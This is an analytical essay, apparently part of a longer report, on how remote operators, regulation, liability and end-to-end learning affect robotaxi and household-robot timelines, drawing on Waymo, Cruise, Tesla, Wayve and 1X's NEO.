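In China, robotaxi companies get permission city by city. Baidu received permits to charge for rides with only passengers in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two months after Cruise began charging in San Francisco. The two countries regulate so differently that regulation is unlikely to have set both dates. A simpler explanation is that the technology became good enough at about the same time in both countries.

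Britain is a better example of the law causing delay. It had no legal route to a commercial driverless service until Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, when Waymo was already selling rides in three American cities. The Act makes a company, instead of the person in the car, responsible for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, and in 2025 it said small pilot services could start in spring 2026.

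### Which brakes apply to robots

Most robots need no equivalent of a road permit. An American warehouse can install a robot, and a family can buy one, without asking any agency. The federal workplace safety regulator has no rule specifically for robots and relies on general duties to guard machinery and protect workers. Robot makers will therefore avoid delays like Waymo's eight-month wait for CPUC approval. This shortens the forecast very little, because waiting for permission accounts for so little of the time that self-driving cars took.

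Safety standards could delay some robots much more than others. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, is voluntary in the United States, but large customers and insurers often expect robots to meet it. It lets a factory protect people with fences, with sensors that slow or stop a robot when someone comes near, or with limits on how hard the robot can press against a person. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops, but a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, so an emergency stop could make it fall on someone nearby. In 2025 engineers were still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. Until customers can rely on such a standard, many will probably keep these robots away from their workers, which would make a robot that can walk through buildings made for people much less useful.

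Home robots face a version of the problem Cruise had when its car pulled over. If something goes wrong while a robot is carrying boiling water or helping an elderly person out of a chair, neither stopping nor carrying on is obviously safe. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but no standard can list every such situation.

Consumer law mostly takes effect after a product is on sale. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve household machines in advance, but companies must report serious hazards quickly and may have to recall the product. Peloton, an exercise-equipment company, sold a treadmill that could pull people and pets underneath it, and a child died. Peloton resisted a recall before agreeing to one in 2021, and later paid a penalty of about $19 million, largely for reporting the hazard too late. A robot maker that hid an injury could destroy its business, even if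 it had never needed a permit.

Liability will probably matter more than permits. Lee classifies cars by who is to blame for a crash. With driver assistance, the human is to blame, so a carmaker can sell unfinished automation to anyone willing to supervise it. A household robot that works while its owner is out has no supervisor, and if it burns a child, the family will blame the manufacturer. Injured American workers usually can't sue their employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right, but they can often sue the company that made the machine. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. Insurers set prices from past claims, and household robots have almost none, whereas Waymo and Swiss Re had 25 million miles of driving to analyze.

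Financial pressure slows the development of general-purpose robots at least as much as it slowed that of self-driving cars. When Ford and General Motors lost patience, they moved their engineers to driver assistance, which was less ambitious but could earn money sooner. Investors in household robots could likewise switch to funding machines that do one job in a laundry or a warehouse. Single-task robots would then arrive sooner, but a robot that can run a household would take longer.

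## Remote operators behind robotaxis and robots

Ford and General Motors gave up on robotaxis because of the cost, and part of the cost of any automated service is the people who help its machines remotely. A robotaxi service saves no labour if each car needs its own remote driver, but it saves nearly all of it if one worker can look after fifty cars. Passengers and people watching a demonstration can't tell the two services apart.

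### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car whose software can't identify which lane is closed at roadworks because the cones are in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question to a pool of remote workers, whom Waymo calls agents, and an available agent with the right training takes it. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what led up to the problem. The agent indicates the closed lane, the car drives on, and the agent returns to the pool.

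The car stays in control throughout and keeps working on the problem while it waits for help. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its agents answer in seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path for the car to follow. The software checks the path against what the sensors detect and may delay or refuse it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following a proposed path. If the car still can't continue, a roadside crew drives it away.

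Waymo's software therefore makes the final decision on how the car moves, but an agent can still cause a mistake. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The software's safety checks did not prevent this, and a check for collisions won't catch every bad answer because a path can be free of obstacles and still be illegal.

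### Why delay matters more for remote driving

In teleoperation, the remote worker steers and brakes, so every delay in the connection affects the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and a command to brake would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 30 mph, the car would travel 22 feet in that half second, even if the driver reacted instantly.

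Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. That limit is probably much higher because the car does its own braking, but an agent who sees an outdated picture can still give a bad answer.

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars. It told Markey that they take over only as a last resort, once the car is stationary or nearly so, and that the software limits them to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 7 feet during a half-second delay. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

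### What the companies disclose

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the Senate commerce committee on 4 February 2026, in answer to Senator Ed Markey, that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). He did not say how many agents there were, but Waymo published a figure two weeks later.

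About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two Philippine cities. A specialist team that deals with collisions and the police works only in the United States. Tesla's remote staff are in Austin and Palo Alto. The figures for Cruise are what the company told CNBC in November 2023, shortly after it stopped its driverless service.

| | Remote staff | How often they help | Can they drive the car? |
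|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | One for every 15 to 20 cars | Every 4 to 5 miles, for 2% to 4% of driving time | No |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 on duty for about 3,000 cars | Withheld | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help the vehicles. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially.

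Waymo may rely on remote agents almost as much as Cruise did. Its figures work out at 43 cars per agent, more than twice Cruise's ratio, but its 3,000 cars include those that are parked or charging, while Cruise probably counted only cars in service. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If cars in service average 15 mph, about 1,600 of them are on the road at a time, which is 23 per agent. If they average 10 mph, it is 34 per agent.

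### How many operators a fleet needs

The number of operators depends on how often machines need help, how long each request takes, and how busy the operators can be:

operators per machine = requests per hour × hours per request ÷ operator occupancy

Occupancy is the share of an operator's time on duty spent handling requests. If each car sends one 30-second request an hour, an operator at 50% occupancy can cover 60 cars. With twenty times as many requests, the operator can cover only three. A home robot that needs ten two-minute interventions an hour takes up a third of an operator's time, so at 50% occupancy two operators can run three robots.

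Operators can't be busy all the time, because requests arrive unpredictably and somebody has to be free to take them. Suppose requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle, 30 seconds on average. If an operator works alone and is busy half the time, each car waits an average of 30 seconds. At 90% occupancy, the average wait rises to four and a half minutes. Ten operators sharing a queue can be busy 90% of the time with an average wait of about 20 seconds. A large company can therefore run more machines per operator than a small one with identical machines.

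Cruise's figures fit the formula well. An agent covering 15 cars that each need help for 2% of driving time would be busy 30% of the time, and an agent covering 20 cars that each need help for 4% of driving time would be busy 80% of the time. The midpoint, 55%, is close to the 50% in the examples.

The formula also shows that Waymo's staffing is consistent with a wide range of request rates. Each of its 70 agents covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. An agent who is busy half the time can take sixty 30-second requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. Waymo's cars could therefore be making nearly as many requests per mile as Cruise's did. Only Waymo can confirm the true rate, which may be far lower because some agents handle collisions and others have to be free for busy periods.

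### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but under some conditions they also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had added this check early in its deployment out of caution, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

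According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars coped for some hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above usual and agents fell behind, so some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and restored most of it the next day.

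Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the state defines as two minutes or more during which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these were related to dark signals, and that ordinary congestion may have caused some. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on, and staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest.

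The total workload does not look overwhelming. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in under an hour. The requests must have bunched together, taken longer than usual or gone to only some of the agents. Waymo hasn't published enough to show which.

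Ordinary requests are easy to staff for because they are nearly independent. One car confused by traffic cones doesn't make a car across town more likely to need help. If 800 cars each send one request an hour on average, the total will exceed 880 in fewer than one of every 300 hours. A power cut removes that independence because every car in the area has the same problem at once. One stranded car can also cause the next request by blocking the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another and that clearing the jam might require releasing particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

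Waymo has since given its staff a way to mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the need for confirmation, and it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they don't prevent other failures that affect many machines at once. A faulty software update could leave thousands of household robots unable to recognise a dishwasher handle on the same morning, and a company that had staffed for average demand would not have enough operators to help them.

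### Delivery robots and NEO

Commercial pavement delivery robots, which carry meals and groceries at about walking pace, have relied on very different amounts of remote help. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were guiding Kiwibot's robots around Berkeley, California. Each worker handled up to three robots and sent them a new waypoint every five to ten seconds. By the formula, a robot at that ratio needs as much labour as a car that needs help twenty times an hour. Starship, a larger company, has claimed that its robots drive themselves 99% of the time. At that rate, one remote worker who is busy half the time could cover 50 robots.

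Such robots could go into service before they were very capable because they are slow and light. At 4 mph, a robot travels only about 3 feet during a half-second delay, and if it can't handle a situation it can usually just stop. A company can therefore start selling deliveries with human help and reduce that labour later. A robotaxi company can't safely do the same by having people abroad drive its cars at 30 mph.

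1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is trying something similar in homes. It opened orders in October 2025 for a humanoid robot called NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. NEO is supposed to do basic chores by itself. For anything unfamiliar, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how the sessions work. The employee, who is in the United States, can connect only after the owner lets them in by voice or phone. They see through the robot's cameras and move its body using a virtual-reality headset. Lights on the robot's head change colour while they are connected.

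These sessions are teleoperation, so a chore done this way does not count as a success for either robot outcome defined at the start. SlashGear reports that a person controlled every task when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in 2025. Fetching a bottle of water took more than a minute, and folding one garment took two minutes.

Owners book sessions in advance, so experts don't have to wait for calls, and keeping them busy with sessions 80% of the time seems achievable. If an expert costs 1X $25 an hour, a one-hour session every day would cost about $940 a month at that rate of use, nearly twice what a subscriber pays. The whole subscription would cover only about half an hour a day. 1X can afford occasional sessions, but it will lose money on each subscriber if customers rely on them for most of their housework.

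### Wages and privacy

Pay matters far less to a robotaxi company. If all of Waymo's 70 agents cost $25 an hour, they would add about 7 cents to the cost of each mile, or about 75 cents to each ride. Replacing half of them with people who cost $5 an hour would save about 3 cents a mile. These wages are illustrative, but they suggest that Waymo could bring all its remote jobs back to the United States without much effect on fares. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, so Waymo may have to bring those jobs back if it passes.

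For the home robot that needs two operators for every three machines, remote labour costs about $17 per hour of housework at the American wage, so the owner might as well hire a cleaner. At the lower wage it costs about $3.30, and a company could sell a robot that does very little by itself. Cheap labour could therefore bring a paid household robot service to market years before an autonomous one, and anyone who mistook that service for an autonomous one would think the forecast had come true early.

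Distance limits remote operation because it delays what the operator feels. If a glass starts to slip and the operator feels it half a second late, the robot has already dropped it. Working slowly helps, but each chore then takes more of the operator's time, which reduces the saving on wages.

Homes also raise a privacy problem that streets mostly don't. A Waymo agent answering a question about cones sees a public road, while a NEO expert sees the inside of somebody's home. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners put rooms off limits, but SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it.

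Teleoperation also creates a security risk. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its design lets nobody steer, brake or accelerate a lorry remotely, so an intruder couldn't either. 1X can't design NEO that way, because Expert Mode depends on remote control.

### Remote control as a source of training data

Remote staff can reduce the need for their own work. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that it can train its system on paths its agents have reviewed. In 2022 about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. If the number of other sessions per mile stayed the same, total sessions per mile fell by almost 90%. Motional gave only the shares, so the drop would be smaller if other kinds of session became more common.

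Teleoperating a robot produces much richer data than assisting a robotaxi remotely. Waymo learns one fact about one scene when an agent tells a car which lane is closed, while 1X can record a complete demonstration for NEO to imitate when an expert guides it through loading a dishwasher. The sessions also concentrate on tasks the robot can't do yet. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a week, 1X would collect 10,000 hours of demonstrations every week in 10,000 homes, and customers would pay at least part of the cost.

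That gives robot companies a reason to accept heavy teleoperation at first, and it may help robots improve faster than cars did. Self-driving companies also learned from human drivers, but they usually had to pay them to sit in test cars. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 contribute data from their homes, though sharing is optional. The network will also copy what the experts do badly, so if they take two minutes to fold a shirt, a robot that imitates them perfectly will too.

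### Was the person removed or only moved?

Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that driverless cars are a little deceptive because, in his view, the companies have moved the person out of passengers' sight rather than removed them. He added that he didn't know the full extent of this.

He is mostly wrong about Waymo if we count hours of labour. Waymo had 70 remote agents for about 1,600 cars on the road, about 4% of the 1,600 drivers an ordinary taxi company would need at work. Taxi drivers also refuel and clean their cars and help passengers, and some of that work has moved to other workers. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, most of whom can't have been remote agents if each agent covered 15 to 20 cars. A robotaxi company may therefore save much less labour than its number of remote agents suggests, although the people who clean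 and charge the cars aren't driving them remotely.

Karpathy's claim is better supported if he means that the service still depends on people, as became clear in San Francisco when the agents couldn't keep up. His description also fits NEO's expert sessions exactly. According to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*, the programmer John Carmack made the same point when he said that such robots are, for now, better described as remotely guided household services.

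The ratio of operators to machines can fall for several reasons, and only some of them are improvements in the machine. Many people will still look to this ratio for evidence that robots are becoming more autonomous.

| What changes | Why the company needs fewer operators per machine | Is the machine more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | It handles more situations without help | Yes |
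| Fewer confirmation checks | Machines act where they used to ask | Only if they make no more mistakes |
| Better tools for operators | Each request takes less time | No |
| Longer waits | Operators are busier | No |
| Easier streets or chores | Fewer hard situations arise | No |
| More idle machines | The company counts machines that are not working | No |

A more informative measure is minutes of human help per hour of useful work, for the same tasks in the same kinds of place, along with how long machines wait and how often they make mistakes. Another useful figure is how often a person's answer changed what the machine did. Markey asked the companies for that figure too, and none of them gave it.

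Waymo's expansion could still provide some evidence. It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At February's ratio, it would need about 470 agents on duty. If it needs only 200 while its cars drive as many hours each day, wait no longer for answers and crash no more often, the software has probably improved a great deal, because new cities usually bring harder situations. If it needs 470, the cars may still have improved, but at most enough to offset the added difficulty of the new cities.

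## Tesla, Wayve and Waymo: does end-to-end learning make the record obsolete?

For most of the cars in this history, engineers split driving into stages and built each one separately. Tesla and the British company Wayve have instead trained a single network to do the whole job, and many developers of general-purpose robots now take the same approach. If the older design caused most of the delay in self-driving, the driving record is a poor guide to robotics timelines.

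### Separate stages or a single network

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a modular system as a chain of stages, each passing information to the next. Perception software reduces sensor readings to a list of objects, each a box with a position and a speed. The prediction and planning stages work only from those boxes, and control software turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Engineers train some stages on labelled examples and write others by hand.

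This design makes a rare error fairly easy to locate. After Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, investigators could see that the software kept reclassifying her and discarding the record of her earlier movements. But each stage throws away information that a later one might have used. For example, a box around a pedestrian does not show that she is looking at her phone. Engineers often fix an error by adding another rule, but they cannot write a rule for every rare situation.

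In an end-to-end system, training adjusts every part of the network together, and no engineer decides what one part should pass to the next. To fix a rare error, engineers collect similar examples and retrain the network. The new version may handle related situations that nobody had thought of, which a hand-written rule rarely does. It may also get worse at something else, because retraining changes numbers the network uses for all its driving. Engineers therefore need to retest everything the car could already do after each fix.

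End-to-end learning is older than the DARPA races. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered the university's Navlab van. It chose among 45 steering directions using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and coarse laser readings. After Pomerleau trained it on simulated road images, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

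In 2016 engineers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a much larger network on about 72 hours of human driving. They added cameras to the left and right of the central one to show how the road looks when a car has drifted, and labelled those images with the steering needed to get back. This reduced the compounding errors that imitation tends to produce. The car steered itself about 98% of the time, with each human intervention counted as six seconds of human driving, which works out to about one intervention every five minutes. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that these early networks could manage only fairly simple highway driving.

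Tesla adopted end-to-end learning with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network from camera to controls replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They describe training such systems in two phases. The network first imitates good human drivers, which makes it competent in common situations but leaves it weak in rare ones. It then practises rare situations, some from the road and some simulated, through reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a wide safety margin. This second phase can make the network better than the drivers it copied, provided the rewards and the simulation are realistic.

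Wayve, founded in 2017, has used end-to-end learning from the beginning and sells its software to carmakers. In 2025 it took test cars, with a person at the wheel, to dozens of cities in Europe, Japan and North America to show that one network could drive in unfamiliar places. Wayve and Uber also announced plans for driverless trials in London, which depended on the British government's planned pilot scheme. Wayve's tour is good evidence that a learned driver can travel widely under supervision, but little evidence about how long it takes to remove the supervisor.

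Waymo combines the two designs. Its foundation model, a large network trained on many driving tasks at once, can learn end to end, but it also produces an explicit list of objects and a map of the road. Separate software uses the list and map to check a proposed path before the car follows it. They also let Waymo simulate traffic with less computation, because it doesn't have to generate a realistic camera image for every moment. The checking software may catch a rare error by the network, but only if the hazard appears in the list or map and the software has a test for it.

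In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov explained why the company kept the extra structure. He said that an end-to-end model combined with a vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, can produce a great demonstration or a driver-assistance product almost immediately. He considered this "not enough" for full autonomy, because the hard problems are in the last 0.0001%. Dolgov had a commercial interest in that opinion, since Waymo had spent years on the structure that Tesla was discarding. Tesla's driverless service, which began about a year and a half later, is a test of his claim.

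### What more data buys

The strongest technical reason to expect faster progress from end-to-end systems is that they improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. In 2025 Waymo's researchers tested this with 500,000 hours of driving data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict how the Waymo car and the road users around it would move. The models received tracked positions and a map instead of raw camera images, so the study covered prediction and planning but not perception.

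Prediction error followed a power law:

error ∝ C^(−b)

C is the amount of computing used in training, and b measures how quickly the error falls as C grows. Each doubling of computing therefore cuts the error by about the same percentage. The best use of a growing computing budget was to increase the size of the model about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Larger models also drove better in simulation, where the car's mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

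NVIDIA's researchers studied a simple end-to-end design in the same year, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They tested each version against recordings of human drivers and in simulation, and asked how much extra data a given improvement would require, such as 5% better prediction. More data generally helped. Their range covers nine doublings, which is wide for an experiment but narrow compared with the improvement a driverless car needs. If each doubling cut the error by 10%, an illustrative figure, nine doublings would cut it by 61%, and a tenfold cut would take 22 doublings, or about 4 million times as much data.

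Crashes could fall faster or slower than prediction error. Much of the error comes from harmless disagreements, as when a human drives at 32 mph and the network predicts 30. Crashes come from a tiny share of moments that barely affect the average error. A developer could halve that average without making those moments any safer, or fix a deadly fault and see almost no change in the average.

A planner, the program that chooses a car's path, can stay closer to a human expert's path than another planner does and still add danger more often. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners on 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. It measured the average distance between each planner's path and the expert's over five seconds, and whether the planner's path added a danger that the expert had avoided. Poutine stayed closest to the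 expert, with an average error of 2.44 metres, but added a danger in 65% of the scenes. RAP had the largest error, 2.62 metres, and added a danger in 51%. Direction explains much of this, because moving a metre towards a cyclist adds as much to the average error as moving a metre towards an empty lane, which is harmless.

These percentages are not crash rates, because the dangers counted included driving that was only poor. The planners were also research programs, and their average errors differed by only 7%. Sun and colleagues found that within a single planner's results, larger errors tended to go with more danger. So better prediction probably makes a car safer, but a developer can't use the scaling curve to calculate when a car will be safe enough to drive unsupervised.

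### The argument from a better starting point

When Patel asked Sergey Levine why robots would not repeat the history of self-driving cars, Levine first pointed to better perception. In 2009, he said, a partly hand-engineered system could give a very good demonstration and then hit a "brick wall" in new places. By 2025, perception systems generalised much better. He also pointed to common sense, which he defined as making reasonable guesses about what might happen without experiencing it first. A pretrained model can guess what may happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no autonomous car could do in 2009.

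Levine said that this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but that it does not make robotics easier than driving.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel raised a bolder version of this argument, about AI systems in general. Patel described an objection people make to the comparison with cars: developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and on getting a model to cope with slightly unfamiliar situations, and pretrained models already provide both. Introducing AI to a new field would then be like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much pretrained models really provide. He said they still make mistakes, have many gaps and do not generalise automatically.

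Waymo's history helps show how much time better perception could have saved. Dolgov told George that image-recognition networks gave the project a big boost in about 2012 or 2013, and that transformers did the same for prediction and planning after 2017. Waymo opened its Chandler service in 2020, about seven years after the first improvement and three years after the second. A company that started in 2013 with the new perception and moved at Waymo's speed would have avoided about four of the eleven years Waymo took. One that started in 2017 would have avoided about eight. Both figures overstate what the networks alone would have saved, because Waymo also spent those years building sensors and collecting data that a later company would have needed.

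The same dates weaken the claim that self-driving developers have only now started using machine learning. They have already benefited from two large improvements in machine learning, and each time they still had years of work left. Pretrained models could be a bigger improvement than either, but we would need results to show that.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving system built on a pretrained vision-language model. NVIDIA trained it to write out the causes of a decision, such as a cyclist ahead, before choosing a path. Compared with a version that produced only paths, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

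Those are useful gains, but adding one nine of reliability would take eight successive cuts of 25%. The comparison may also understate the value of pretraining, since the simpler version could have benefited from it too. NVIDIA itself describes end-to-end systems trained by imitation as brittle in rare, dangerous situations, which is closer to Karpathy's view than to Patel's.

### How quickly Tesla removed the person

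Tesla is the best test of whether end-to-end learning makes the record obsolete, because it replaced its older design and then ran a public driverless service. It began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. According to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, it removed monitors from cars there in January 2026, about two years after version 12.

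| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Began public rides with safety staff on board | 2018, Phoenix | June 2025, Austin |
| Began public rides with nobody on board | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Time between the two | About 2 years | 7 months |
| Reached 10 million driverless miles | End of 2023 | December 2026 at the earliest |
| Time since driverless public rides began | About 3 years | At least 10 months |

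Tesla was clearly faster at both stages, but its driverless service was extremely small at first. In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is about 2,100 miles a day, which 14 busy taxis could cover. UA.News reports that Tesla's whole robotaxi network also drove fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter than in the first.

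Mileage then grew very fast. Tesla announced that it had passed a million driverless miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), and a week later it was 3.6 million. By then the fleet was covering about 75,000 miles a day, as much as around 500 busy taxis would.

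On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. The driverless total had been doubling about once a month, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 9 million by then. The claim could therefore refer to driverless miles alone, though Tesla would have to publish a breakdown to confirm this. Even if all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla was about where Waymo had been three years earlier.

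By mid-October Tesla had logged driverless miles in six cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami. Austin had 68% of the miles, and the three Florida cities together had 5%. UA.News also lists Fort Worth, where Tesla had 24 cars, and reports a launch in San Antonio late in the year, though Tesla did not say whether safety operators would be on board there. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human drivers because Tesla lacked the permits for a driverless service in California.

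Tesla looks larger when measured by cars than by miles. In November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla robotaxis and 1,321 Waymos registered, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But a registered car may not be carrying passengers, and Waymo has many more cars in other states.

End-to-end learning is not the only reason for Tesla's speed. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's sensors and other hardware cost about ten times as much per car as Tesla's, and Tesla owns its vehicle factories. Tesla also entered a market where Waymo had already spent years getting passengers and officials used to driverless cars. Waymo uses a more structured design and still added about 120 million driverless miles in 2025 alone, so fast growth does not require an end-to-end system like Tesla's.

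The two-year figure also depends on counting from version 12. By then Tesla had a huge fleet of customers' cars that could record driving, and years of experience designing their cameras and computers. In October 2016 it had published a video of a car apparently driving itself. Tesla first offered a ride with no employee in the car a little over nine years after that video, about as long as Google's project took to get from its ten routes to the Chandler service.

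### Tesla's crash record and remote operators

Tesla's early record looked poor. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) described the company's reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA. Fortune (2026) used estimated mileage to calculate a rate of about one crash every 57,000 miles. Most of the cars still had safety monitors at the time. The rate is a poor measure of danger, because companies must report many trivial bumps that human drivers never report to the police.

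Later filings suggest that most of Tesla's incidents were very minor. By November NHTSA's file contained 43 reports, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash and a maximum of 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). The speeds were low partly because Tesla ran its driverless rides mainly on slower streets and avoided highways.

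Tesla says its cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.1 million driverless miles to 18 October. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over that distance. If Tesla's cars crashed at the estimated human rate, they would have had about a 2% chance of setting off no airbags. That is fairly good evidence that they drive better than humans on those streets, provided the human estimate fits those streets. The pedestrian and cyclist result is almost no evidence so far, because cars that crashed at the human rate would have had a 59% chance of hitting none.

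The injury figure needs more caution because, as Tesla Mag explains, Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. The company left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The same rule would make Waymo's record look much better too, because other drivers often hit its cars from behind.

An NHTSA report also seems to conflict with Tesla's total of zero. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph in September 2026, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla may have left the crash out because a monitor was on board, since its total excludes monitored trips, or because it disputes the injury. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes,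 Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that one of Tesla's new two-seat Cybercabs had a monitor on board in August, so the company had not removed monitors from every vehicle.

The mileage is still too small to judge the rate of serious injuries. At the human rate of about one serious crash every 5 million miles, a fleet would have a 54% chance of covering 3.1 million miles without one, and about a 14% chance of covering 10 million.

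Tesla's remote staff also caused some of its crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) reported that five of the 36 reports available in October involved a remote operator who had taken control. One operator drove a car into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. In Houston, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road drove it up a grassy slope and into a tree stump, according to Electrek (2026). All five crashes happened at low speed, and the figures do not show how often operators take over, because Tesla keeps that secret. But they show that the software sometimes got stuck in places where an ordinary driver would not need help.

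In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) listed four incidents and no crashes. The agency had not decided whether the allegation was correct, but imitating human drivers could produce this kind of fault, since many of them speed past schools. Engineers working on a modular system could write the limit into the planner. With a single network, they would have to change the training examples or rewards, or add a separate check like Waymo's.

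### Has Waymo become faster at opening cities?

Patel's comparison assumes that taking a working car to a new city is relatively quick, and Waymo's record partly supports him. Waymo began testing around Phoenix in 2016 and opened its driverless service in Chandler more than four years later. It announced its Denver service in September 2025 and opened it a year later. Waymo took almost five years to go from one service area to five cities, then added nine more in the next 13 months.

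That second comparison exaggerates how much faster each launch became, because Waymo now prepares many cities at once. A company with more staff and cars can open more cities a year even if each one takes as long as before. The drop from over four years to about one is better evidence, though Phoenix was where Waymo first learned to run a service. Better networks, more money and practice probably all contributed, but we can't tell from the dates how much each did.

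Waymo has also opened in new cities more slowly than it planned. In February 2026 it operated in six metropolitan areas and intended to add 20 cities during the year, according to Fortune (2026). By September it had added eight. One was San Antonio, where flooding had already forced Waymo to suspend service. The suspension lasted five months, according to UA.News. The software could drive there well enough to carry passengers, but Waymo discovered the flooding problem only after opening.

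Tesla seems to need even less time with monitors in later cities. It offered rides without them in Dallas from April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and in Miami from 3 July. But these launches were very small. UA.News counted only five Tesla robotaxis in Miami late in the year, when Waymo was running dozens of cars even in its newest cities. Launching five cars in one district after a short delay is a much weaker result than launching a citywide service after the same delay.

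### Which part of the delay remains

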